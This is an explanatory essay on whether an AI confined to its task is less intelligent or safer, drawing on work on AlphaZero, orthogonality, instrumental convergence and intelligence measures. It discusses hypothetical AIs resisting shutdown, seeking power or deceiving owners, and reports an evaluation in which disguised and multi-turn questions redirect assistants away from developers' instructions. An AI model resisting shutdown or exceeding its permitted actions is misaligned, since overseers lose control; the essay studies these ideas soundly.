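# Whether an AI System Confined to Its Task Is Less Intelligent, or Safer

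## The question and the ideas behind it

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Engines have played better than the best humans for decades, but none can decide to stop playing chess and do something else. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn two claims from this: that the engine lacks something full intelligence requires, and that its confinement to chess matters for safety, because confinement affects how far the system's skill could carry over to other activities and which goals it might come to pursue.

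AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, is a well-documented example of what the inability consists of. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). The designers encoded a chess move as the piece's starting square (64 options) and a way of moving it (73 options), so the network assigns probabilities to 64 × 73 = 4,672 candidate moves. They set the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescaled the rest. A search procedure then simulates continuations and chooses a legal move. None of the 4,672 candidates represents an action outside the game. The version of AlphaZero that plays Go does have an output for passing,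 but a pass is a legal move in Go.

AlphaZero could resign a game of chess, but Silver and colleagues chose the rule for when it did. They set its threshold at a 5 per cent win rate, and had the rival engine Stockfish resign after ten consecutive moves at a deficit of about nine pawns. Resigning under such a rule ends one game without letting the system quit chess, and the next game begins with the same moves available.

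### The two claims

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, makes the first claim when he contrasts a chess engine with a general intelligence, which could learn to win at chess and could also choose not to. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) draw a similar contrast in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They point out that an adult playing a small child may let the child win, since the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and that a player may feel morally bound to leave the game for something more important. They consider this capacity to step back from a problem part of general intelligence.

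Müller and Cannon also raise the question behind the second claim, which is why nobody regards game-playing programs as a threat to humanity when they are already superhuman at their games. They observe that a chess program has no knowledge of the rest of the world, or even of what chess pieces look like, and that it is hard to see how it would get from the board to anything else. They compare it with a machine imagined by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, which also has the goal of playing chess as well as possible. Omohundro's machine works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would improve its chess, and in the extreme case that killing all humans would. The two machines have the same task but differ in the range of actions they can consider, and the second claim is about that range as much as about goals.

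Saying that a system "cannot" take up another task could mean that it has no concept of the task, that it never considers the task as an option, that it has no motive to act on it, or that something outside the system stops it.

### Tasks, agents and goals

In this report, a task is what a system's designers or users have assigned it to do, as they would describe it. AlphaZero's task is to win at chess. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the agent is the entity whose intelligence is in question, and the environment is the problem or situation it faces. AlphaZero's environment consists only of a board, a set of rules and an opponent. A delivery robot's environment includes pavements, weather and pedestrians, most of which its designers could not have listed in advance.

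An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help it reach a final goal. In chess, winning the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal. A good player will give up their own queen when doing so forces checkmate.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong says it is tricky to determine which things have goals, so he uses an informal test under which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. Having a goal in this sense doesn't imply having feelings or wishes. AlphaZero passes this test for chess. When Silver and colleagues started matches from each of the twelve openings most popular among human players, AlphaZero convincingly beat Stockfish from all of them.

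A system's task is what people asked it to do, while its final goal is what the finished system steers towards. The two can differ because building or training a system is an imperfect way of giving it the intended goal. Armstrong notes a further trap, familiar from ordinary programming, in which designers instil exactly the goal they specified and realise only afterwards that it was not the one they wanted. A system with a fixed task can therefore still pursue something other than what people intended.

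Narrow and general systems differ in range. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on common features of many published definitions to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A chess engine achieves one goal in one kind of environment, so it is narrow however well it plays. The "language agents" that the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) are at the other end of the range. A user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model plans how to achieve it, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in, so the same agent can book a journey and repair a program.

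The difference is one of degree, and it also depends on whether "general" describes the learning method or the trained system. Silver and colleagues call their learning algorithm general-purpose, with some justification, since they applied it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost no adjustment. But they trained a separate instance for each game, so the trained chess player is as narrow as any other chess engine.

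This leaves open whether a general intelligence must also be able to judge its own goals. A language agent that takes up whatever objective its user types in has a kind of goal flexibility, but Deutsch means a system that chooses new goals for itself.

### The orthogonality thesis

Much of the dispute concerns what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". The name comes from geometry. If intelligence and final goals are two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, a position on one does not determine the position on the other. Bostrom's examples of goals that could accompany great intelligence are deliberately pointless, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island or making as many paperclips as possible.

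Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He separates this from rationality in any richer sense with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and says only that such a man could still be superb at planning. The thesis therefore allows that some goals are foolish or wrong, but it rules out inferring that a system has sensible goals because it is very intelligent.

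The words "more or less" exclude some awkward cases. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. A goal also counts as an agent's own only if it connects with how the agent makes decisions, and that connection may require some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, who defends the thesis, writes that it is false "taken literally". He excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. Müller and Cannon, who criticize how others use the thesis, similarly take the qualification to exclude paradoxical goals but not to place any ethical limit on what an intelligent system could want.

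The thesis is also a claim about which systems are possible. Bostrom says in a note that it concerns logical possibility, and that giving a very intelligent system some chosen goal might be hard in practice. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, expresses it as the claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal, somewhere in the space of designs, whether or not anyone would want to build it. His weak form of the thesis says only that such an agent exists, while his strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient. To argue for the strong form, he asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without being paid.

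Some objections miss this point about possibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an absolute separation between intelligence and values is unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of organisms. It affects which minds a given process is likely to produce, and so how much the thesis matters in practice, but it does not show that other combinations of intelligence and values are impossible. Careless supporters of the thesis also confuse what is possible with what is likely. Even if a superintelligent paperclip maker could exist, it would take further evidence about how companies build their systems to show that those systems will probably have alien goals. Armstrong accepts this, writing that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

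AlphaZero fits the orthogonality thesis rather well, since it combines great skill with one unchanging goal. Nobody could give it the goal of making paperclips without rebuilding it, but that does not make it a counterexample, because Yudkowsky says explicitly that particular designs may suit only particular goals. Having a fixed final goal is different, however, from being confined to a task. Bostrom's paperclip maker never changes its final goal, yet it can study physics, run a company or deceive its owners if any of these would yield more paperclips. AlphaZero also has a fixed goal, but the only actions it can take are chess moves.

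### Instrumental convergence

The paperclip maker's freedom of action matters because of a second idea of Bostrom's, instrumental convergence. He argues that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual examples are staying in operation and gaining resources.

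Tarsney repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose only final goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though it places no value on survival itself. It has this reason only if its goal extends some way into the future and it could later do something to help achieve that goal. To act on the reason, it must also understand that it has an off switch and be able to do something that affects the switch.

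How far the idea goes is disputed, and Tarsney has tried to make it exact. He models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events ending in outcomes, and that always takes the branch with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, he assigns each outcome a random utility between 0 and 1. The random draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any range of assignments. Roughly, an instrumental goal is convergent if an agent with randomly drawn utilities is more likely than not to have reason to pursue it.

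Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, against recent sceptics who had found no satisfactory argument for it. He also proves that no such goal ranks all the options an agent might face, so in many situations an observer who knows nothing of the agent's final goals cannot predict its choice at all. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. AlphaZero is about as far from that as an agent can be. Switching it off would stop it from winning, just as switching off the robot would stop its errand, but none of AlphaZero's 4,672 moves affects the switch.

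### Why the claims are not direct opposites

The two claims about the chess engine answer different questions, though people often treat them as rival verdicts, one dismissive and one approving. The first is about what the engine lacks, and the second is about how that lack affects the system's conduct and the people around it. The same property can be both a limit and a safeguard. A tram cannot leave its rails, which makes it less versatile than a car but also means that people need to look out for it only on streets with rails.

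So a person can accept both claims or only one. Someone who uses "intelligence" in Bostrom's sense can deny that a fixed goal makes a system less intelligent, and still think that a chess engine is harmless because it is confined to a small set of actions. Someone else can agree with Deutsch that the engine is not fully intelligent, but doubt that a fixed task would make a system that knows about electricity supplies much safer.

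The claims conflict only if one also assumes that general competence and the ability to leave one's task come together or not at all. If that is true, every safeguard that removes the ability also reduces competence, and anyone who builds a general system has to give up the safeguard. If it is false, a system could be good at many things and still act only on what people had assigned to it. The chess engine is poor evidence either way, because it is both narrow and unable to leave its task, and we cannot tell which of the two makes it harmless.

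## What "cannot entertain a different task" can mean

Confinement is any condition that keeps a system from acting on a task other than its own. It has four kinds:

- Missing concept: the system cannot represent the other task at all.
- Missing option: the system can represent the other task but never considers it as something to do.
- No motive: the system considers the other task but is not moved enough to act on it.
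- Outside barrier: something external stops the system from acting on the other task.

Considering an action, in this sense, only means including it in the comparison that leads to a choice. A program can do this without experiencing the act of choosing.

In the most basic case, a system cannot entertain a different task because it has no concept of that task. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) devised a logic in which an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Someone who has never heard of mortgages, for example, has no opinion on whether they are a good idea. Similarly, if a system has no concept of a task, it makes no sense to ask whether the system would prefer to be doing that task.

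### Four systems compared

A simple thermostat's only input is the temperature of the room, and its only outputs are heating on and heating off. It cannot represent any other task. It is also limited from outside, because its wires lead only to the boiler, but removing that limit would achieve little. If someone wired the thermostat to an incubator, it would keep eggs warm by working exactly as it did before, though people would describe its task differently.

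A chess engine such as AlphaZero also has no concept of anything outside its game. But its network may give an illegal chess move a high probability, which the surrounding program then sets to zero. This is an outside barrier if "the system" means the network, but if it means the whole program, the illegal move never becomes an option. The kind of confinement can therefore depend on where we draw the system's boundary.

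A chat model instructed to stay on one subject can usually answer many questions about the subjects it is supposed to avoid. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a language model on a clinical research platform, meant only to answer questions about the platform's configuration or documentation. If a user asked it for a diagnosis, giving one could breach regulations or professional norms even if the diagnosis were correct.

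Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well such instructions work. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and gave them to a range of language models. They then asked each assistant 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also asked disguised versions, which another language model had reworded to look like part of the assistant's job without changing the content. In English, Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99 per cent of the plain questions but only 29 per cent of the disguised ones. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 70 per cent and 4 per cent respectively. Some commercial models of 2025 did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused at least 95 per cent of both kinds.

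A missing concept cannot explain these refusals, because a model that refuses a plain question will often answer it when it is reworded. It is more natural to say that the model lacks a motive, meaning that it can handle the request but gives more weight to its instructions. But training may have made refusal so automatic that the model never weighs the request, in which case it lacks the option. Lei and colleagues varied the wording of the questions but not the stakes, so their results don't settle which of these two explanations is right.

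A chat model's confinement can depend on how much influence its instructions have when it answers. In many of the failures, the model seems not to recognise that the question belongs to another task. However, when the researchers followed each disguised question with a short instruction to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Llama-3.3's refusal rate rose from 4 to 85 per cent, although the addition contained no information about the question's subject.

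A developer can also put a barrier around a chat model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) presents a gate that rejects or reroutes requests outside the intended domain. When the gate stops a request, it doesn't matter how the model would have answered. According to the paper, the gate may wrongly accept some requests. The outcome then depends on how the model responds.

A person who cares about nothing but chess still has the concepts of most other human activities, and usually nobody is stopping them from taking one up. If they think about visiting a friend but decide they would rather study openings, they lack a motive to visit. If the visit never occurs to them, it is a missing option.

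Psychologists can study these two stages separately. Morris, Phillips and colleagues did so in nine experiments, reported in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. In the first, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had quickly rejected. They rated 66 per cent of these foods above the midpoint of a scale for how much they generally liked them, but only 49 per cent above the midpoint for how well the foods suited the restrictions. Because the foods that came to mind were mostly ones people usually liked, a suitable but less familiar dish could be left out without anyone deciding against it.

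The lists relied on people's memory of what they had just been thinking, and that memory may be imperfect. People typically reported considering two to four options, and more if they had more time, so someone who misses an option in a hurry may think of it when given longer. Some omissions seem more persistent. *The psychological representation of modality* (2018) suggests that people tend to leave out morally bad possibilities even when they have no good reason to.

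### Weak and strong accessibility

A system may also be able to think about a claim but unable to accept it. Müller and Cannon complain that writers who warn about AI draw a seemingly arbitrary line between the thoughts that are accessible to a superintelligent Go program and those that are not. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), that "accessible" has two meanings. A proposition is weakly accessible to a system if the system can think about whether the proposition is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is true.

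Häggström argues that anything weakly accessible to humans must also be weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since by definition it has all our cognitive abilities. The same does not hold for strong accessibility. His example is the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent system is less likely to conclude this, because it is false and intelligence includes the ability to avoid false conclusions.

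Häggström applies this to the claim that keeping a promise is better than not keeping it, everything else being equal. If a program's only goal is to win at Go, and "better" means better by the standard of that goal, the claim is false. The program could fully understand the claim and still reject it. Häggström recognises that this reply depends on what "better" means. Someone who believes in objective moral truths may not accept his reading.

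If a task is not even weakly accessible to a system, the system has a missing concept. The other kinds of confinement are all compatible with weak accessibility. A missing option, for example, is a task the system could think about but never does. Strong accessibility doesn't guarantee a motive. Häggström imagines the Go program working out that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments and carrying on anyway, because its goal is to win at Go, not to obey the commandments.

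### A model of considered options

Economists have a simple way to represent the difference between rejecting an option and never considering it. Let F be the set of actions the system could take, and let C be the subset it considers. The system then picks the best action in C.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) studies choices of this kind and gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results. She picks the best item on that page, though she might have preferred something on the second. An observer who assumes that she looked at everything may wrongly conclude that she likes her choice best. Similarly, when a product sells badly, consumers may dislike it or may not have noticed it, and the manufacturer needs a different remedy in each case.

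Suppose a delivery company has a program whose goal is to save driving time and whose task is to plan routes. The program can choose between two route plans, which would save 6 or 8 hours a week. It could also save 10 hours a week by changing the warehouse's opening hours, which would serve the same goal but is outside its task.

Suppose one version of the program has only the two route plans in its C, so it never evaluates changing the opening hours and picks the plan worth 8. A second version evaluates all three actions but subtracts a penalty of 5 from any action outside route planning. Changing the opening hours then scores 10 − 5 = 5, so this version also picks the plan worth 8. An observer would see the same behaviour from both.

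If the business grows and the change of opening hours becomes worth 14, the version with the penalty gives it a score of 14 − 5 = 9. That is higher than 8, so it changes the hours. The other version still picks the route plan, and would do so however much the change was worth. The two versions can also choose differently if the task itself goes badly. If road closures reduce the two route plans to 3 and 4 while the change of hours is still worth 10, the version with the penalty makes the change, because 10 − 5 = 5 is higher than 4. The other version never considers the change, so it picks the route plan worth 4.

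The other two kinds of confinement fit into the same example:

| Kind of confinement | Why the program leaves the opening hours alone when the change is worth 10 | What it picks when the change is worth 14 | What would lead it to make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | It has no way to represent opening hours | The route plan worth 8 | Redesign or retraining |
| Missing option | It can represent them, but C does not include changing them | The route plan worth 8 | Something that adds the change to C, such as a suggestion from a user |
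| No motive | C includes the change, but the penalty reduces its score to 5 | The change, with a score of 9 | A worth above 13 |
| Outside barrier | It has no access to the warehouse's settings, so the change is not in F | The route plan worth 8 | Access to the settings |

The table assumes that the program cannot get past the outside barrier. If the program could get past it but lost 4 by doing so, the barrier would work like a penalty. Breaking through would not be worthwhile at 10, since 10 − 4 = 6 is less than 8, but it would be at 14, since 14 − 4 = 10 is more than 8.

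### What raising the stakes can show

High enough stakes will get a system to do something it is merely disinclined to do, but not something it is unable to do. In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) used this kind of distinction to argue that most mental illnesses are best modelled as extreme preferences rather than constraints. That conclusion is contested, but the test behind it is useful. *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* calls it the "Gun-to-the-Head Test": if alcoholics stop drinking when someone points a gun at them, sobriety was an option all along. A reply, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, illustrates inability with a paralysed person, who cannot walk however dire the consequences.

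The test is much better at showing that an option was available than at showing that it wasn't. *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* says that if the threat makes no difference, the act is highly likely, though not certain, to be impossible. In the delivery program, for example, someone who tried values of 10, 11 and 12 for the change of opening hours would see no difference between the version with the penalty and the version that never considers the change. With a penalty of 1,000, the two would look the same in almost any test, and with an unlimited penalty, no increase in the stakes could distinguish them.

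High stakes can also change what a system considers. In the example, the version with the missing option cannot respond to a worth of 14 because it never looks at that option. But a person who hears that an important decision is coming may spend longer on it and think of more possibilities. Masatlioglu and colleagues allow for decision makers who choose what to examine by weighing the options' likely value against the effort of inspecting them. If such a decision maker acts differently when the stakes rise, they may have considered the new choice before and not wanted it, or they may not have considered it at all.

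Inability and disinclination can also occur together. Someone with a broken foot might climb stairs to escape a fire, but the injury still affects more than their preferences. It makes climbing harder and more painful, and it may make some movements impossible.

Masatlioglu and colleagues offer another test, which is to remove an option. They assume that removing an option the decision maker never considered leaves C unchanged. So if removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the decision maker must have considered that option and preferred the original choice to it. Suppose a third version of the program examines only the first two actions on a list, which contains a change to the opening hours, a route plan worth 6 and a route plan worth 8, in that order. With a penalty of 5 on the change, the program compares 5 with 6 and picks the plan worth 6. If someone deletes the change from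 the list, the program compares 6 with 8 and picks the plan worth 8. The different choice shows that the change of hours was in C.

The removal test can't distinguish the two original versions, because both would still choose the plan worth 8. It also depends on the assumption about C. Without an assumption of that kind, as the economists note, any set of choices fits any set of preferences, because one can always say that the decision maker ignored every other option. A designer who can inspect how a program generates and scores its options therefore has better evidence than someone who sees only its choices.

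### Flexible ends and flexible means

The delivery program can leave its task without changing its goal. When it alters the opening hours it is no longer planning routes, but it is still saving driving time. "Cannot entertain a different task" therefore runs together two limits, one on the ends a system can pursue and one on the means it can use. A system can have either limit without the other:

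| | Narrow range of means | Wide range of means |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end | AlphaZero, which tries to win and can only make chess moves | Bostrom's paperclip maker, which would study physics or run a company to get more paperclips |
| Changeable end | A chess engine with a setting that makes it try to lose | A language agent that books a journey for one user and repairs a program for the next |

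Deutsch's claim that a general intelligence could choose not to win at chess is about the goals a system can have. Omohundro's imagined chess machine has the same goal as an ordinary chess engine, but it is dangerous because of the means it uses to win, which include seeking computing power and electricity. A system with a fixed goal may therefore act very unpredictably.

Häggström says the closest human counterpart to a single-minded superintelligence may be a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The addict does whatever it takes, but always for the same thing. Häggström describes the machine's rigidity as steadfastness rather than an inability to think outside the box. In the terms used here, the machine could conceive of other ends but would have no motive to pursue them.

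### Who does the redirecting

In both of the table's examples of a changeable end, someone else makes the change. Likewise, Lei and colleagues turned each language model they tested into 21 different assistants by giving it 21 sets of instructions, and none of the models chose its own job. A thermostat with a dial is also redirectable in this sense, since turning the dial changes its target temperature.

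It also matters who can redirect the system. The disguised questions let users redirect the assistants against the developers' instructions, and one success made the next easier. Lei and colleagues gave five models the role of a human-resources helper, opened each conversation with a disguised question that the model had previously accepted, and then asked further questions. All five refused fewer disguised questions than before. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 69 to 3 per cent, and that of Qwen-3 (30B), the most resistant model, fell from 95 to 70 per cent.

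A system's ability to redirect itself is separate from how easily others can redirect it. A stubborn person may ignore everyone's advice about their career and then one day decide to change it. Häggström gives an example of a machine that changes its own final goal. A paperclip maximiser is captured by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's source code. The captor offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal to ecosystem preservation. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. The maximiser works out that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

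In the model of considered options, "rewrite my goal" is another action in C, and the maximiser uses its current goal to score that action. It can therefore give up its final goal without judging that goal to be a poor one. Deutsch means more than this when he describes a system that chooses new goals for itself.

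## What definitions and tests of intelligence say about changing goals

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this definition into a formula, Legg and Hutter had to decide how an agent gets its goals. They considered building the goal into the agent, but this would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would be more flexible, but it would exclude agents without language, and it doesn't work very well even with a dog. They chose a reward signal instead. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

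An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework always pursues reward, but its task changes from one environment to the next. Similarly, a dog in training may only ever want treats, but its trainer can teach it many tricks by changing what earns a treat.

One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If the game paid for wrong guesses instead, guessing one would win half the time, but guessing zero or two would win three-quarters of the time, so the player should switch to either of those. The framework counts this as a different environment because the reward rule has changed, even though the coins behave as before. An agent that learns from its rewards will adapt to the new rule, unlike one built to always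 guess one.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

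Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

| Agent | Expected rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 |
| Stronger generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Weaker generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The stronger generalist beats both specialists, but the weaker one loses to the specialist in the simplest environment. To match that specialist, a generalist must earn about 0.57 in every environment, since the weights add up to 0.875 and 0.5 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.57. A specialist can therefore outscore a generalist if its one environment has enough weight. The specialist in the most complex environment would lose even to a generalist that earned only 0.15 everywhere.

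Chess is a relatively complex environment, so it has little weight in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, would get a very high reward in chess but do badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards after which observations, usually takes the action with the best record, and otherwise acts at random. That program would play terrible chess, but it could exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter also point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help.

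These rankings depend on debatable choices. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the shortest program runs. In the three-environment example, another machine might swap the weights of the simplest and most complex environments. The first specialist's score would then fall from 0.5 to 0.125 without any change in its abilities, and both generalists would keep their scores. Legg and Hutter argue that changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the shortest program, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But a difference of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

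*Intelligence via ultrafilters* also criticises the measure for favouring agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. Skill at a complex task, such as running a hospital, would therefore probably add very little to the score.

### An ideal agent that never chooses its goal

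The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent from Hutter's earlier work. Before each action, AIXI assigns a probability to every environment it might be in, based on the environment's simplicity and how well it fits what has happened so far. It then compares possible courses of action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that AIXI has the top score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

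AIXI could learn chess and then stop playing once something else gave more reward, so it isn't confined to a task. But it always pursues reward, and no step in its procedure evaluates whether reward is worth pursuing. An agent that could choose its own final goals would score no higher for having this ability, and would score lower whenever its choice led it away from reward. Müller and Cannon's player, who leaves a game for something more important, would score lower in a chess environment unless the environment also rewarded the more important thing.

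The score doesn't distinguish inability from unwillingness either. An agent that earns nothing in an environment may lack a concept, an option or a motive. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent could be intelligent without wanting to use its intelligence, but say such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure performance, but it means that a system that refuses many tasks may be more capable than its score suggests.

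### Skill, learning and difficulty

A high score at a task can also overstate a system's intelligence, because designers can supply the skill through built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Suppose two programs begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. A test of skill would rate them equally, but by Chollet's definition the program that needed only 20 games is more intelligent.

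Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of learning a broad range of other tasks. Good chess impresses us in a person because nobody is born knowing how to play, so the person must have learned it using abilities that would have served for many other things. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the researchers who created it and regards the program as their product.

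AlphaZero complicates this because it gained its skill through a learning algorithm. That algorithm learned three different games, so it is arguably intelligent in Chollet's sense, though the strength of that argument depends on how much practice it needed. The argument is much weaker for the trained chess player, which after training applies a skill without acquiring new ones.

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, presents a similar idea by comparing two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been. If each destination is a goal, Beth is much more flexible. But the map doesn't determine where she should want to go, and she would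 be just as flexible if someone else always chose her destination.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring a model's generality instead of its intelligence. They would judge a model by its expected performance across the range of tasks that matter, without assuming that a single trait called intelligence explains that performance. They compared language models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that developed from Chollet's work, with the same models' results on LMArena, which reflects human preferences between models. A model that did better on one did not necessarily do better on the other.

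However, two systems can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot a system's success rate against difficulty. The area under the curve measures capability, meaning how much difficulty the system can handle overall. They define generality separately, as 1 divided by the spread of the successes around their average difficulty, so a smaller spread means greater generality.

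Their formula has a weakness, which shows up in three imaginary systems facing problems with difficulties from 0 to 8:

| What the system solves | Area under the curve | Spread (Dhar and colleagues) | Spread (earlier formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 4, nothing harder | 4 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Half of the problems at every difficulty | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 4, everything harder | 4 | 2.3 | 5.7 |

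All three are equally capable by area. Dhar and colleagues' formula makes the system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 twice as general as the one that solves half of the problems throughout, as they intend. But it also makes a system that fails every easy problem as general as the first. The formula they adapted avoids this by measuring how far the successes lie from the easy end. It subtracts the area from twice the average difficulty of the successes, multiplies the result by the area, and takes the square root.

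A chess engine's generality depends on which tasks the test includes. If the tasks are all chess problems, an engine that solves the easy ones and most of the hard ones is very general. If they also include giving directions and boiling an egg, the engine fails many trivial tasks while solving some extremely hard ones, so its generality is low. Whether the engine chose to play chess doesn't affect its generality in either case.

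### Changing the goal of a video game

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) uses the Atari game Frostbite to contrast people with DQN, a neural network that learns to play by trial and error. In the game, the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo before a polar bear arrives. The paper says that people understand the game well enough to "invent or accept new goals", cope with changes in what they see, and explain the game to others.

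If someone asks an experienced player to catch as many fish as possible and forget about the igloo, the player can start straight away, because what they know about floes, birds and crabs still applies. DQN learns to estimate how much future score each action will bring. If the score no longer reflects the goal, those estimates become much less useful, and DQN will probably need more training with a new reward.

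The remark about new goals is an observation about human players. To measure how people and programs differ, researchers would have to give both the same new goals and compare how much practice each needed. Even then, the comparison might not isolate goal flexibility. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* discusses the complaint that such comparisons are unfair because people bring extensive experience to a new problem and DQN does not. Someone who switches easily from building igloos to collecting fish may rely on a lifetime's knowledge of objects and animals, and a program with the same knowledge might switch easily too.

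A test can also change the game without changing the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes variants of Frostbite that recolour the display, move the ice floes, remove the birds or change the number of enemies. A program could handle all of these and still be unable to pursue any goal except a high score. In Legg and Hutter's framework, moving a floe and changing the goal each create another environment, so an agent's total score would not show which kind of change it found difficult.

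Giving a new task to a language model is much easier than giving one to DQN, because a user can describe it in words. The model may still perform the new task worse than a familiar one.

### Task switching and human intelligence

Psychologists have studied whether people who are better at switching tasks also do better on intelligence tests. Switching is one of the executive functions, the mental processes that control how people handle information. *Binet's Error* describes a widely cited division of these functions into three: inhibition (suppressing a dominant response), updating (roughly, working memory) and shifting (switching between tasks or mental sets). The three overlap, with correlations between them ranging from 0.42 to 0.63, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

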